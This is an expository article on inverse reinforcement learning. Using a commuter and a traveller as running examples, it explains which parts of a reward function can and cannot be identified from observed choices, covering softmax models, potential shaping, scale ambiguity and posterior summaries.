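# Full posteriors and point estimates when inferring rewards from behaviour: what each shows about identifiability

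## Inferring rewards from behaviour: the problem and its vocabulary

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

A commuter drives from home to work each morning. At several junctions she can take either a fast road past warehouses or a slower one along the river. An observer with a log of her turns wants to know how much she minds a minute of driving and how much she enjoys a minute of river view. The log doesn't record these two numbers, which are her weights on time and scenery. The example is adapted from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017), where the observer learns only how long each journey took.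 *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the same problem on a much larger scale, in which a team estimated a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

How accurately a reward must be inferred depends on what it is for. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) distinguishes reward learning, where the reward is of interest in itself (as in models of animal and human learning), from apprenticeship learning, where it is a step towards behaving as well as the expert does. A navigation app that only has to suggest roads the commuter will like can tolerate errors in her reward weights if they lead to the same roads, but a planner who wants to know how much she would gain from a riverside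 bypass needs more accurate weights.

### The commuter as a Markov decision process

The standard description of the commuter's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the commuter, a state is the junction where she is waiting, an action is the road she takes out of it, and the transition probabilities describe where that road leads. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so if an earlier traffic jam still affects the roads ahead, the state has to include it. In most IRL work, the observer knows everything in the MDP except the reward, or can estimate the rest separately.

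A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare actions the observer also needs their long-run value, which the optimal Q-function supplies:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

For the commuter, the value of turning onto the river road is the reward from its first stretch plus the discounted value of the best route from there.

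A separate reward for every state and action would mean a great many unknowns, so researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state or action:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(s,a).$$

Each of the commuter's routes has two features, minutes of driving and minutes of river view, and her reward parameters are the weights on them, $w_{\text{time}}$ (presumably negative) and $w_{\text{scenery}}$. This is a considerable simplification. If she takes the river road because there is a bakery on it, the inferred $w_{\text{scenery}}$ will be too high.

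### From a reward to a probability for each action

A reward determines which actions are better. To learn from data, the observer also needs a behavioural model, a rule that turns values into a probability for each action. The simplest rule is exact optimality, under which the commuter always takes the road with the highest $Q^*$. If she took the second-best road even once, the observer would have to rule out what may well be her true weights, because the rule gives that choice a probability of zero. Rawat and Rust point out that people in the same observed state typically make different choices, which a deterministic rule cannot account for.

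Most of the literature therefore uses softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality or, in economics, the multinomial logit:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\}}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strictly choices follow value. At $\beta = 0$ the commuter picks among the roads at random. As $\beta$ grows she takes the best road more often, and in the limit she is again the exactly optimal agent (if two roads tie for best, she splits her mornings between them). Between these extremes she sometimes takes a worse road, but the worse the road, the less often she takes it.

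The softmax formula has more than one explanation. Economists suppose that the commuter always takes the road she values most, but that her valuation includes shocks the observer cannot see, such as her mood that morning. If the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, her choices appear to the observer to follow softmax. Machine-learning researchers more often suppose that the agent receives a bonus for entropy, meaning for behaving unpredictably. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two accounts imply the same policy and the same distribution of data when their scales match, so no record of the commuter's choices, however long, could show which account is true of her.

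Both derivations replace the plain maximum in the equation for $Q^*$ with a smoothed one. Ramachandran and Amir keep the plain maximum, as do many later Bayesian papers. The two versions agree when there is only one choice to make, but over a long sequence of junctions they can assign somewhat different probabilities to the same turn.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Suppose the log contains $n$ turns, each a pair of a state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$. If the commuter keeps the same policy throughout, and each choice depends only on her current state, the probabilities of the separate turns multiply:

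$$L(w,\beta) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\{\beta\, Q^*(s_t,a_t;w)\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{\beta\, Q^*(s_t,a';w)\}}.$$

This is the likelihood, a function of the weights with the log held fixed. The full probability of the log also includes the transition probabilities, but these do not depend on the weights, so they cancel when one pair of weights is compared with another. With two weights and a known $\beta$, the likelihood is a surface over a plane, and its height at each point is the probability of the turns she actually took under those weights. Ramachandran and Amir treat the inverse temperature $\beta$ as a given number that expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. For an observer who does not know $\beta$, the likelihood is a function of three unknowns.

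The maximum-likelihood estimate is the point where this surface is highest: the weights on time and scenery that make the commuter's recorded turns most probable. A Bayesian observer adds a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that expresses what the observer believed before opening the log, perhaps that she dislikes driving and that neither weight is enormous. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over her weights after the observer has taken the log into account:

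$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto L(w)\, p(w).$$

The choice of prior depends on the problem. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution within fixed bounds for an observer with no opinion about the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace distribution when most states probably have little reward. They propose a distribution with peaks at both ends of the range for planning problems with a few valuable goals.

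There are several ways to summarise the posterior. The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is its peak, the most probable pair of weights for the commuter given the log and the prior. With a uniform prior, it equals the maximum-likelihood estimate, as long as that estimate lies within the bounds. The posterior mean is the average of all the candidate pairs, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. A 95 per cent credible interval for the scenery weight is a range that contains that weight with posterior probability 0.95, after averaging over the observer's uncertainty about the time weight.

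Researchers have disagreed about which single point to report. Ramachandran and Amir favour the mean because it minimises the expected squared error. They also argue that posteriors in IRL typically have several peaks, so a single peak represents them badly, and they prove that the best policy for the mean reward minimises the expected loss of value over the posterior. In 2011 Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the mean includes infinitely many rewards inconsistent with the observed behaviour. In their example, five states lie in a row, with the large reward at the right-hand end, and the expert always heads right. The optimal policy for the posterior mean turns back at the left-hand end, while the policy for the MAP estimate matches the expert's.

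The example is fair, but the prior causes part of the problem. Choi and Kim confine both unknown rewards to the range from 0 to 1 and use priors much wider than that range, which pulls the average of each reward towards the middle before any data arrive. The mean and the MAP estimate differ here because the posterior is broad and lopsided; they would nearly agree if it were narrow and symmetrical. An observer who received only one of the two estimates would not learn the posterior's shape.

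### Ill-posed from the start

Russell (1998) formulated inverse reinforcement learning as a machine learning problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credited him with observing that the problem is ill-posed, in the sense that it has no unique solution even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) made this a central issue of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They called it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal.

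The simplest member of that set is a reward of zero everywhere. If no road is worth anything to the commuter, whatever she does is optimal. Choi and Kim note that any constant reward has the same effect. Ng and Russell addressed this by preferring rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives. This is a sensible way to pick an answer, but the preference comes from the researcher and adds no evidence about the commuter.

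Economists had encountered the same problem earlier and called it the identification problem. Rawat and Rust trace it to work by Hotz and Miller in 1993 and by Rust in 1994. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, still start from the "feasible set", which contains all the rewards that explain the same observed behaviour, and note that these rewards may lead to different policies when the setting changes.

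Softmax choice rules out the zero reward in most cases. Under a zero reward, the formula predicts that the commuter will use both roads equally often, which is very improbable if her log shows her taking the river road nine mornings out of ten. Other ambiguities remain, because some changes to a reward leave every softmax probability unchanged.

### Structural and weak identification

Uncertainty about a reward has two sources, which call for different responses. Several rewards can explain the behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations, and in practice the demonstrations are limited. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons for distrusting a point estimate.

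A quantity is structurally unidentified if no amount of data of a given kind could determine it, because different values predict the same behaviour. Suppose that on every river road near the commuter's home, the extra minutes of driving equal the minutes of view. Each choice then depends only on the sum of her two weights, so even ten years of data would not reveal the weights separately. Adding a road with a long view and a short delay would make the weights distinguishable, as would a trustworthy assumption about one of them.

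A quantity is weakly identified if enough data would determine it but the data at hand leave it very uncertain. Her weights are weakly identified if the roads differ in the right way but the log covers only one week, in which case more mornings will help. In practice, an observer with a single wide posterior may not know whether the weights are weakly identified or not identified at all.

The scale of a reward is the common factor by which all its weights can be multiplied. The ratio is the size of one weight relative to another, which doesn't change with the scale. For the commuter, it is the number of extra minutes she would drive for a minute of river view. The data often determine the ratio much better than the scale, as Kangasrääsiö and Kaski found in a simulated grid world. The likelihood surface then has a ridge, a line or curve of parameter values along which the likelihood is constant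 or nearly constant. If the ratio is certain and the scale is not, the ridge lies along a straight line through the origin. Separate credible intervals for the two weights would both be wide and would not show that their ratio was known precisely.

A point estimate keeps the location of the surface's peak and discards the shape around it. Two commuters could have the same best-fitting weights even if one log produces a steep, round hill and the other a long ridge. We could trust both weights in the first case, but perhaps only their ratio in the second. If the ridge is perfectly flat, there is no single peak, and a fitting program returns whichever point on the ridge its search happened to reach. Standard errors recover some of the lost information because they measure how sharply the surface curves at the peak. But they describe one symmetrical hill, so they miss a ridge that bends or a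 second peak some distance away. Ramachandran and Amir use an MDP with only four states to show how easily rival explanations arise. The expert keeps returning to a state that leads at random to itself or to two others, and a high reward at any one of these three states would explain the behaviour.

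## Deriving what choices can and cannot fix

An observer can find out which parts of a reward are structurally unidentified before collecting any data, by changing the reward, recomputing the choice probabilities and checking whether they differ. If they are the same, the observer cannot tell the two rewards apart from any log of choices.

### A single choice

Suppose first that the commuter makes just one choice, between roads that all lead straight to work, so that $Q^*(s,a)$ is simply the reward $r(a)$. Dividing the softmax probability of one road by that of another and taking logarithms gives

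$$\log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \beta\,[r(a) - r(b)].$$

These log odds contain everything her choices can show about the reward, and they stay the same under two changes. The first multiplies every reward by a positive number $k$ and divides the inverse temperature by $k$, so the product on the right is unchanged. The second adds a constant to every road's reward, which cancels in the difference.

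If she takes the river road on nine mornings out of ten and the warehouse road on the tenth, the log odds are $\log 9$, or about 2.2. The river road is then worth 2.2 units more to her if $\beta = 1$, or 22 units more if $\beta = 0.1$. We can't tell from her choices alone whether she has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or a weak one and chooses carefully.

A third road lets the observer learn a ratio as well. Suppose the rewards are 5 for the river road, 3 for the warehouse road and 2 for the motorway. The river road is worth 2 more than the warehouse road and 3 more than the motorway, and the ratio of those differences stays the same under both changes. The second change does alter the ratio of the rewards themselves, since adding 10 to every reward turns 5 to 3 into 15 to 13. Choices therefore determine ratios of reward differences, but a ratio of rewards has no meaning until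 something fixes the zero point.

The same caution applies to ratios of weights. If the observer gives each road its own weight, adding 10 to all the weights leaves the predicted choices the same, so their ratios are arbitrary. Weights on minutes of driving and minutes of view have a fixed zero point. A road with no view gets nothing from $w_{\text{scenery}}$, whatever the weight's value, and adding a constant to both weights would change the reward of a long road more than that of a short one. The ratio of these weights is therefore meaningful as long as driving time and viewing time vary independently across roads. Measurable features don't always fix a zero point. If the observer had instead recorded the shares of each journey spent beside the river and elsewhere, the two shares would add up to one on every road, so adding a constant to both weights would change every road's reward by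 the same amount.

The scale problem arises in any model, not just softmax, where the agent picks the option with the largest sum of reward and random noise and the size of the noise is unknown. Multiplying all the rewards and noise by the same positive number doesn't change which sum is largest, so the agent makes the same choice every time.

### The same symmetry in three published models

Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled drivers passing 272 roadside sensors in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza. They derived softmax choice from Gumbel noise, whose scale, $\alpha$, corresponds to $1/\beta$. The expected value of being at location $s$ satisfies

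$$v(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{s'} \exp\{[r(s,s') + \gamma v(s')]/\alpha\},$$

where $r(s,s')$ is a weighted sum of features of the leg from $s$ to $s'$. Now multiply all the weights and $\alpha$ by $b$. If $v$ solved the old equation, $bv$ solves the new one, because $b$ cancels inside every exponent and the $\alpha$ in front supplies the factor outside. The probability of each next location depends only on $[r(s,s') + \gamma v(s')]/\alpha$, where $b$ cancels again. This is Proposition 6 of the paper: the likelihood of a trajectory does not change. The proposition allows any $b$ other than zero, but a noise scale must be positive, so $b$ has to be positive too.

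Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues conclude that even an infinite sample identifies only the ratios of the weights to $\alpha$, and they set $\alpha$ to 1. The proposition proves that the scale can't be identified, but it doesn't prove that the ratios can be. Whether they can depends on the features.

An older version has Gaussian noise, which economists call the probit model. In Singh, Chopin and Whiteley (2012), in *Bayesian Learning of Noisy Markov Decision Processes*, the agent compares actions by the expected value of the state that each leads to, plus noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Writing $V$ for the vector of state values, their equation 8 is

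$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid V, \Sigma) = p(\mathcal{D} \mid \sqrt{z}\,(V + c\mathbf{1}),\, z\Sigma)$$

for every positive $z$ and every real $c$. The square root appears because a covariance is in squared units. The constant $c$ drops out because the transition probabilities of each action sum to one, so the expected value of every action rises by $c$.

The equation concerns the values of states, from which the reward can be calculated. In this model the reward depends only on the state, and with a known discount factor $\gamma$ it equals $V(s)$ minus $\gamma$ times the best expected value of the next state. Multiplying $V$ by $k$ multiplies the reward by $k$, and adding $c$ to $V$ adds $(1-\gamma)c$ to the reward. Singh and colleagues also built their sampling algorithm on this symmetry.

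The third model has two agents with opposed interests. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, studied zero-sum games in which each player responds to the other's strategy by softmax with the same temperature $\tau$ (again $1/\beta$). The payoffs are a weighted sum of known features with weights $\theta$. Taking log odds turns the equilibrium conditions into a linear system,

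$$X\theta = \tau y,$$

where $X$ comes from the features and the players' observed strategies and $y$ from the log odds of their actions. If $(\theta, \tau)$ solves it, so does $(k\theta, k\tau)$. Watching the opponent as well does not help, since a careful pair playing for small stakes and a careless pair playing for large ones reach the same equilibrium.

One simulation shows how much assuming the wrong temperature affects the inferred weights. The true temperature was 2 and the true weight vector had length 1. A standard method missed the true weights by a distance of 0.14 when it assumed the correct temperature, 0.50 when it assumed a temperature of 1, and 1.04 when it assumed 4. The last two errors are almost exactly the 0.5 and 1 that halving and doubling the true vector would produce.

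### Sequences of choices and potential shaping

At most junctions the commuter is also choosing which junction to reach next, and this opens a much larger gap. Let $h$ be any function that assigns a number to each state, called a potential. Potential shaping replaces the reward by

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The reward here may depend on the next state $s'$. Averaging over next states gives the form that the agent plans with:

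$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

To see that the softmax policy stays the same, try $Q'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - h(s)$ as the Q-function for the new reward. Substituting it into the right-hand side of the equation for $Q^*$ gives

$$r'(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} \left[Q^*(s',a') - h(s')\right] = Q^*(s,a) - h(s),$$

because the terms in $h(s')$ cancel. So $Q'$ solves the equation, and for $\gamma < 1$ the solution is unique. At any given junction, $h(s)$ is the same for every road. It multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the same factor, $\exp\{-\beta h(s)\}$, and disappears. The proof also works for the smoothed maximum, which falls by $h(s')$ when every Q-value at $s'$ falls by $h(s')$.

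Suppose that at one junction the river road leads to a bridge and the warehouse road to a roundabout, with immediate rewards of 2 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of $-5$ at the bridge and zero at every other junction lowers the river road's reward by 4.5 to $-2.5$ and leaves the warehouse road's at 1. Every road out of the bridge gains 5, which is worth 4.5 one step earlier, offsetting the loss, so the commuter makes the same turns. Those turns therefore fit both the original reward, under which the commuter enjoys the river, and the new one, under which the commuter dislikes it but puts up with it for what lies beyond the bridge.

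Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case of shaping, with $h(s) = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. This holds only if the decisions go on forever. In the Fortaleza model, a trip ends at its destination, which has a value of zero by definition, so adding a positive constant to the reward for every leg would favour routes with more legs and change the choice probabilities.

### How large the ambiguity is

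In a problem with an entropy bonus and a known temperature, Cao and colleagues describe every reward that could lie behind a given policy. Take a policy that gives every action a positive probability, and pick any function $v$ on the states. Their Theorem 1 proves that exactly one reward produces this policy with $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

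If two rewards produce the same policy, subtracting one reward's equation from the other's cancels the logarithm and leaves a shaping term, whose potential is the negative of the difference between the two value functions. So when the temperature is known, shaping is the only ambiguity in $r(s,a)$.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 20 junctions and three roads out of each, the reward has 60 numbers. The probabilities at each junction sum to one, so the policy provides only 40 independent numbers. The missing 20 are the values $v(s)$, one for each junction.

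Setting $v$ to zero everywhere makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the policy, divided by $\beta$. An agent with this reward considers only the immediate reward of each road. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that this reward is good enough for some purposes. Along any endless sequence of states, the discounted shaping terms add up to $-h(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, because each later term cancels against its neighbour. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves the difference in value between any two policies unchanged. An observer can work out how much better one way of driving to work is than another without learning the true reward, provided that the roads and the discount factor stay the same.

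When rewards depend on the next state, the observer can also move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the agent's choices, as long as the average stays the same, because the agent plans with expected rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this $S'$-redistribution in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the bridge is open with probability 0.8 when the commuter gets there. A reward of 2 whether it is open or shut has the same average as a reward of 3 when it is open and $-2$ when it is shut, so both lead to the same choices. If roadworks then reduce the probability to 0.5, the averages become 2 and 0.5, and the observer's old data cannot show which is right. Rewards on transitions that never occur can take any value without affecting the agent's choices.

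Skalse and Abate proved exact results for three kinds of agent with a known discount factor. For two of them, the softmax agent that plans with $Q^*$ and the agent with an entropy bonus, the policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution (Theorems 45 and 46). Both theorems assume a fixed temperature. If the observer assumes the wrong temperature, the inferred reward is multiplied by a positive constant, but the ranking of all policies is still correct. A correct ranking may be enough for a navigation app if the roads stay the same.

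An exactly optimal agent reveals far less about its reward. The observer learns only which actions are best in each state, and Skalse and Abate show in Theorem 47 that this identifies the reward only up to an "optimality-preserving transformation". Such a transformation gives each state an arbitrary new value, then sets rewards so that the best actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions fall short of it by any margin. If a commuter always takes the river road, the observer can't tell whether the commuter finds the warehouse road slightly worse or unbearable. Except in a problem with one state and two actions, there are always rewards that share the same optimal policies but rank the remaining policies differently. Mistakes are informative because the frequency of worse choices shows how much worse they are.

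These guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies in the same order, to 1. If the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones in even a single state, some pairs of rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well are at distance 1, or arbitrarily close to it, in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes. This is a worst case over all conceivable rewards, many of which would be bizarre. Still, a riverside bypass would change the road network, so a planner cannot predict its benefit from a record of past choices alone.

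### Why ratios need a restriction

The ratios of reward differences that could be identified from a single choice cannot generally be identified from a sequence, because shaping can change the differences. In the bridge example, it changed the difference between two roads from $+1$ to $-3.5$. To identify a ratio, the observer has to consider only a family of rewards that excludes most shaping terms.

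Writing the reward as a weighted sum of features is one such limit. With a known temperature, two sets of weights $w$ and $w'$ produce the same softmax policy exactly when some potential $h$ satisfies

$$\sum_i (w'_i - w_i)\,\phi_i(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

for every state and action. If no combination of the features has this form, apart from the one with all weights zero, the choices determine the weights. With an unknown temperature they determine the weights up to scale, so the ratios are fixed. Two or three features will usually pass this test in a large road network, because the shaping terms occupy only a small part of the space of possible rewards.

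Some natural features fail it, however. Suppose the observer adds "kilometres closer to work" as a feature of each leg. Without discounting, every complete route from home to work has the same total for this feature, the distance between the two. Its weight could therefore be anything, and so could the ratio of that weight to the others. This is why Proposition 6 does not guarantee that the ratios are identifiable. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues estimate their model without discounting, so they could not identify the weight on such a feature even though they fix the noise scale.

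*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a way to look for such directions in models with linear features and a fixed temperature. It uses the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature) of the loss that its method minimises. With unlimited data, this loss equals the negative log-likelihood up to a constant factor. Moving the weights along a direction of zero curvature does not change the policy. The paper's main result is that the squared error in the weights, weighted by this curvature, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. Errors along a flat direction count as zero in this measure, so the result does not limit them.

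A different restriction makes the reward depend only on the state, so the commuter cares where she is, not how she got there. Each choice then compares the values of the places she could go next. If one choice reveals the difference in value between the bridge and the roundabout, and another reveals the difference between the roundabout and the market square, the observer can work out the difference between the bridge and the market square. Cao and colleagues prove that with predictable transitions, the reward is identified up to an added constant if and only if such chains of comparisons link all the states. The result extends to random transitions if the agent has enough distinct actions.

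The chains do not always connect all the states. For example, a commuter might alternate strictly between morning and evening states, and choose only between different morning states or between different evening states. Adding $c$ to every morning reward and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every evening reward would leave her choices unchanged, because the change to each morning's reward cancels with the discounted change to the next evening's, and any shift that remains is the same for all the options she compares.

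The assumption that the reward depends only on the state can also be partly tested. The observed policy gives about one equation for each combination of state and action, but a state-only reward has only one unknown for each state, so many policies fit no such reward. When the equations have no solution, the observer knows that this assumption or some other part of the model is false.

Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for agents with a deadline. The agent's policy changes as the deadline approaches, so if the reward is the same at every step, each step gives new equations for it. If the final reward is known and the actions are varied enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. If the reward can change from step to step, all of the original ambiguity remains.

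Many economists take a more direct approach and set the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. This gives one condition per state, which matches the number of missing values. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this by fixing the average reward under a reference policy. The resulting rewards describe the agent only if the condition is true, for example, if staying at home really is worth nothing to the commuter. Otherwise the condition is a normalisation, and a different reference action would have produced different rewards from the same log.

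### What anchors the scale

Requiring a reward to be linear or state-only does not determine its overall scale, because doubling such a reward gives another of the same form. The scale has to be set using information other than the choices.

One possible anchor is a known inverse temperature. The observer divides the log odds by $\beta$ to get reward differences in absolute units. The other is a reward component of known size. Suppose some roads charge a toll, and the observer defines one unit of reward as the value of one pound to the commuter, so that the weight on money is $-1$. Her choices determine $\beta w_{\text{money}}$ and $\beta w_{\text{time}}$. The observer gets $\beta$ from $\beta w_{\text{money}}$, then divides $\beta w_{\text{time}}$ by $\beta$ to get the cost of a minute in pounds.

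Virk and colleagues assume that they know the length of the whole weight vector. Under that assumption, they prove that the observed equilibrium determines both the weights and the temperature if and only if the columns of $X$ are linearly independent and the players do not choose completely at random. Their estimator first finds $\theta/\tau$ by least squares and then uses the known length to separate the two. In the simulation described above, its error was 0.12, about the same as with the correct temperature. This "blind" method does not need to be given the temperature, but it does need the length. If the assumed length is wrong, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the direction of the weight vector and the ratios between weights are unaffected. In simulations, they varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and the error in direction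 stayed low throughout.

Setting $\beta$ to 1, as van der Laan and colleagues do, is a choice of units, although it looks like the first kind of anchor. It expresses each reward relative to the noise in that agent's choices. If one commuter's weight on time is estimated at $-2$ and another's at $-4$, the second may mind the driving time twice as much or may choose twice as consistently.

All of these results assume exponential discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ as much. People often seem closer to hyperbolic discounting, with weights of $1/(1+kt)$, which can reverse their preferences as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone who can buy a gym membership for a reward of $-1$, then exercise for $-16$, then enjoy the benefits for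 30. With $k=1$, the full plan is worth $+1$ at first, but once the membership is paid for, exercising is worth $-1$ and going home is worth 0. The paper shows that the behaviour of such agents generally does not contain enough information to identify even the correct optimal policy.

The table lists what unlimited data of each kind would fix. Except in the last row, discounting is exponential with a known factor.

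| Agent and permitted rewards | What the choices fix | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, single choice, $\beta$ known | Reward differences | A common constant |
| Softmax, single choice, $\beta$ unknown | Ratios of reward differences | A common constant and the scale |
| Softmax or entropy-maximising, sequential, any reward, $\beta$ known | Differences in value between policies in the same environment | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |
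| The same, $\beta$ unknown | The ranking of policies in the same environment | Shaping, redistribution and the scale |
| The same, reward linear in given features, $\beta$ unknown | Ratios of weights, if no combination of features is a shaping term | The scale |
| Entropy-maximising, reward on states alone, $\beta$ known | The reward up to a constant, if comparisons link all states and actions are varied enough | A common constant |
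| Exactly optimal, any reward | The best actions in each state, if the agent uses all of them | The size of every shortfall and the ranking of the other policies |
| Softmax-like, non-exponential discounting | In general, not even the optimal policy | More than shaping, redistribution and scale |

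## A worked example: one traveller, two weights and an unknown noise level

A traveller has two routes to the same destination, and the faster one costs more. She loses $w_t$ units of reward for each minute of travel and $w_c$ for each pound she spends, so both weights are positive numbers. She makes a single choice each time, by softmax with inverse temperature $\beta$. If the fast route saves her $m$ minutes and costs $p$ pounds more, the log odds that she takes it are

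$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{fast})}{\pi(\text{slow})} = \beta\,(m\,w_t - p\,w_c).$$

An observer who knows the times and prices but none of the three parameters watches the traveller make 200 choices. In the first hundred, the fast route saves 10 minutes and costs £2 more, and she takes it 50 times. In the second hundred, it still saves 10 minutes but costs £1 more, and she takes it 73 times.

### What the two frequencies determine

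An even split means log odds of zero, and 73 choices against 27 mean log odds of $\log(73/27)$, or 0.995. This gives two equations:

$$10\beta w_t - 2\beta w_c = 0, \qquad 10\beta w_t - \beta w_c = 0.995.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $\beta w_c = 0.995$, and the first equation then gives $\beta w_t = 0.199$. Dividing $\beta w_c$ by $\beta w_t$ cancels $\beta$ and gives $w_c/w_t = 5$ minutes per pound. The traveller would accept up to five extra minutes to save a pound, so she values her time at 20 pence a minute, or £12 an hour.

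As before, the choices do not determine $\beta$. An inverse temperature of 0.1 with weights of 1.99 and 9.95 fits the log perfectly, and so does an inverse temperature of 10 with weights of 0.0199 and 0.0995. A traveller with either set of values would take a new route that saves 15 minutes for an extra £2 on 73 per cent of occasions. *logitr* (2022), which describes a program for fitting models of this kind, explains that the fitted coefficients are relative values with no units, whereas a willingness to pay is an amount of money.

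Two equations in two unknown products have a solution whatever the frequencies are, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. Suppose the fast route is also smoother, and the traveller would pay 50 pence for that alone. At the price where she is indifferent, she is paying only £1.50 for the ten minutes, so the true ratio is 6.7 minutes per pound. An observer who leaves out comfort still gets a perfect fit, but with a ratio of 5. A third offer could reveal the mistake. If the fast route saved 20 minutes for an extra £3, the model without comfort would predict that she takes it 73 per cent of the time, and the model with comfort 62 per cent.

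In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) say that calculating a value of time from such coefficients requires exogeneity, which means roughly that anything the observer left out is unrelated to the times and prices. They list six reasons why someone might avoid a toll road, including a school deadline, a gap in the GPS record and not knowing about the road, and warn that an unrestricted reward model can absorb all of them. The ratio of 5 therefore holds only if the two routes differ in nothing but time and price.

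### How precisely 200 choices measure each quantity

If the traveller takes the fast route with probability $q$, the log odds estimated from $n$ choices have a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nq(1-q)}$. That is 0.200 for the £2 offer and 0.225 for the £1 offer. Writing $L_2$ and $L_1$ for the two log odds, the solution of the equations is

$$\beta w_c = L_1 - L_2, \qquad \beta w_t = \frac{2L_1 - L_2}{10}.$$

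The errors in $L_1$ and $L_2$ are independent, so their variances add. The standard error of $\beta w_c$ is $\sqrt{0.225^2 + 0.200^2} = 0.301$, or 30 per cent of its value. For $\beta w_t$ it is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.225^2 + 0.200^2}/10 = 0.049$, or 25 per cent.

The standard error of the ratio is 10 per cent, or half a minute per pound. The errors in the two products have a correlation of 0.95, because both products depend on the same two frequencies, so most of the error cancels in the division. If the errors were unrelated, the ratio would have a standard error of 39 per cent.

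This precision comes from the £2 offer, which happens to leave the traveller indifferent and so gives the exchange rate between minutes and pounds directly. Her choices on the £1 offer show how sharply she responds when the price moves away from that point. If she had taken the £1 offer 80 times instead of 73, both products would be 39 per cent larger, but the ratio would still be exactly 5. If she had taken the £2 offer 55 times instead of 50, the ratio would fall to 4.4.

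The standard error of the ratio comes from the delta method, which replaces a curved function with its tangent at the estimate. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that this gives the same standard error as a model in which the ratio is itself a parameter. The symmetrical 95 per cent interval runs from 4.0 to 6.0 minutes per pound. An interval based on how fast the likelihood falls on each side of its peak runs from about 3.6 to 5.9. Hess notes that this second kind of interval does not depend on how the analyst writes the model. In this example, its longer lower side also describes the 200 choices better.

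With 10,000 choices of each kind, all these errors would be ten times smaller, about 1 per cent for the ratio and 3 per cent for the products. The first 200 choices identify the products only weakly. The extra choices would not help identify the inverse temperature, which is structurally unidentified.

### Adding a prior

Suppose the observer puts independent standard normal priors on $\log\beta$, $\log w_t$ and $\log w_c$. Suppose also that the record is so long that there is no sampling error, and that the estimated products are exactly 0.2 and 1, which correspond to frequencies of 50 and 73.1 per cent. The likelihood then restricts the three parameters to a ridge. The ridge is a straight line in logarithms, because adding any amount to $\log\beta$ and subtracting it from the logs of both weights leaves the products unchanged. Every point on the ridge fits equally well, so the prior alone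 determines which point has the highest posterior.

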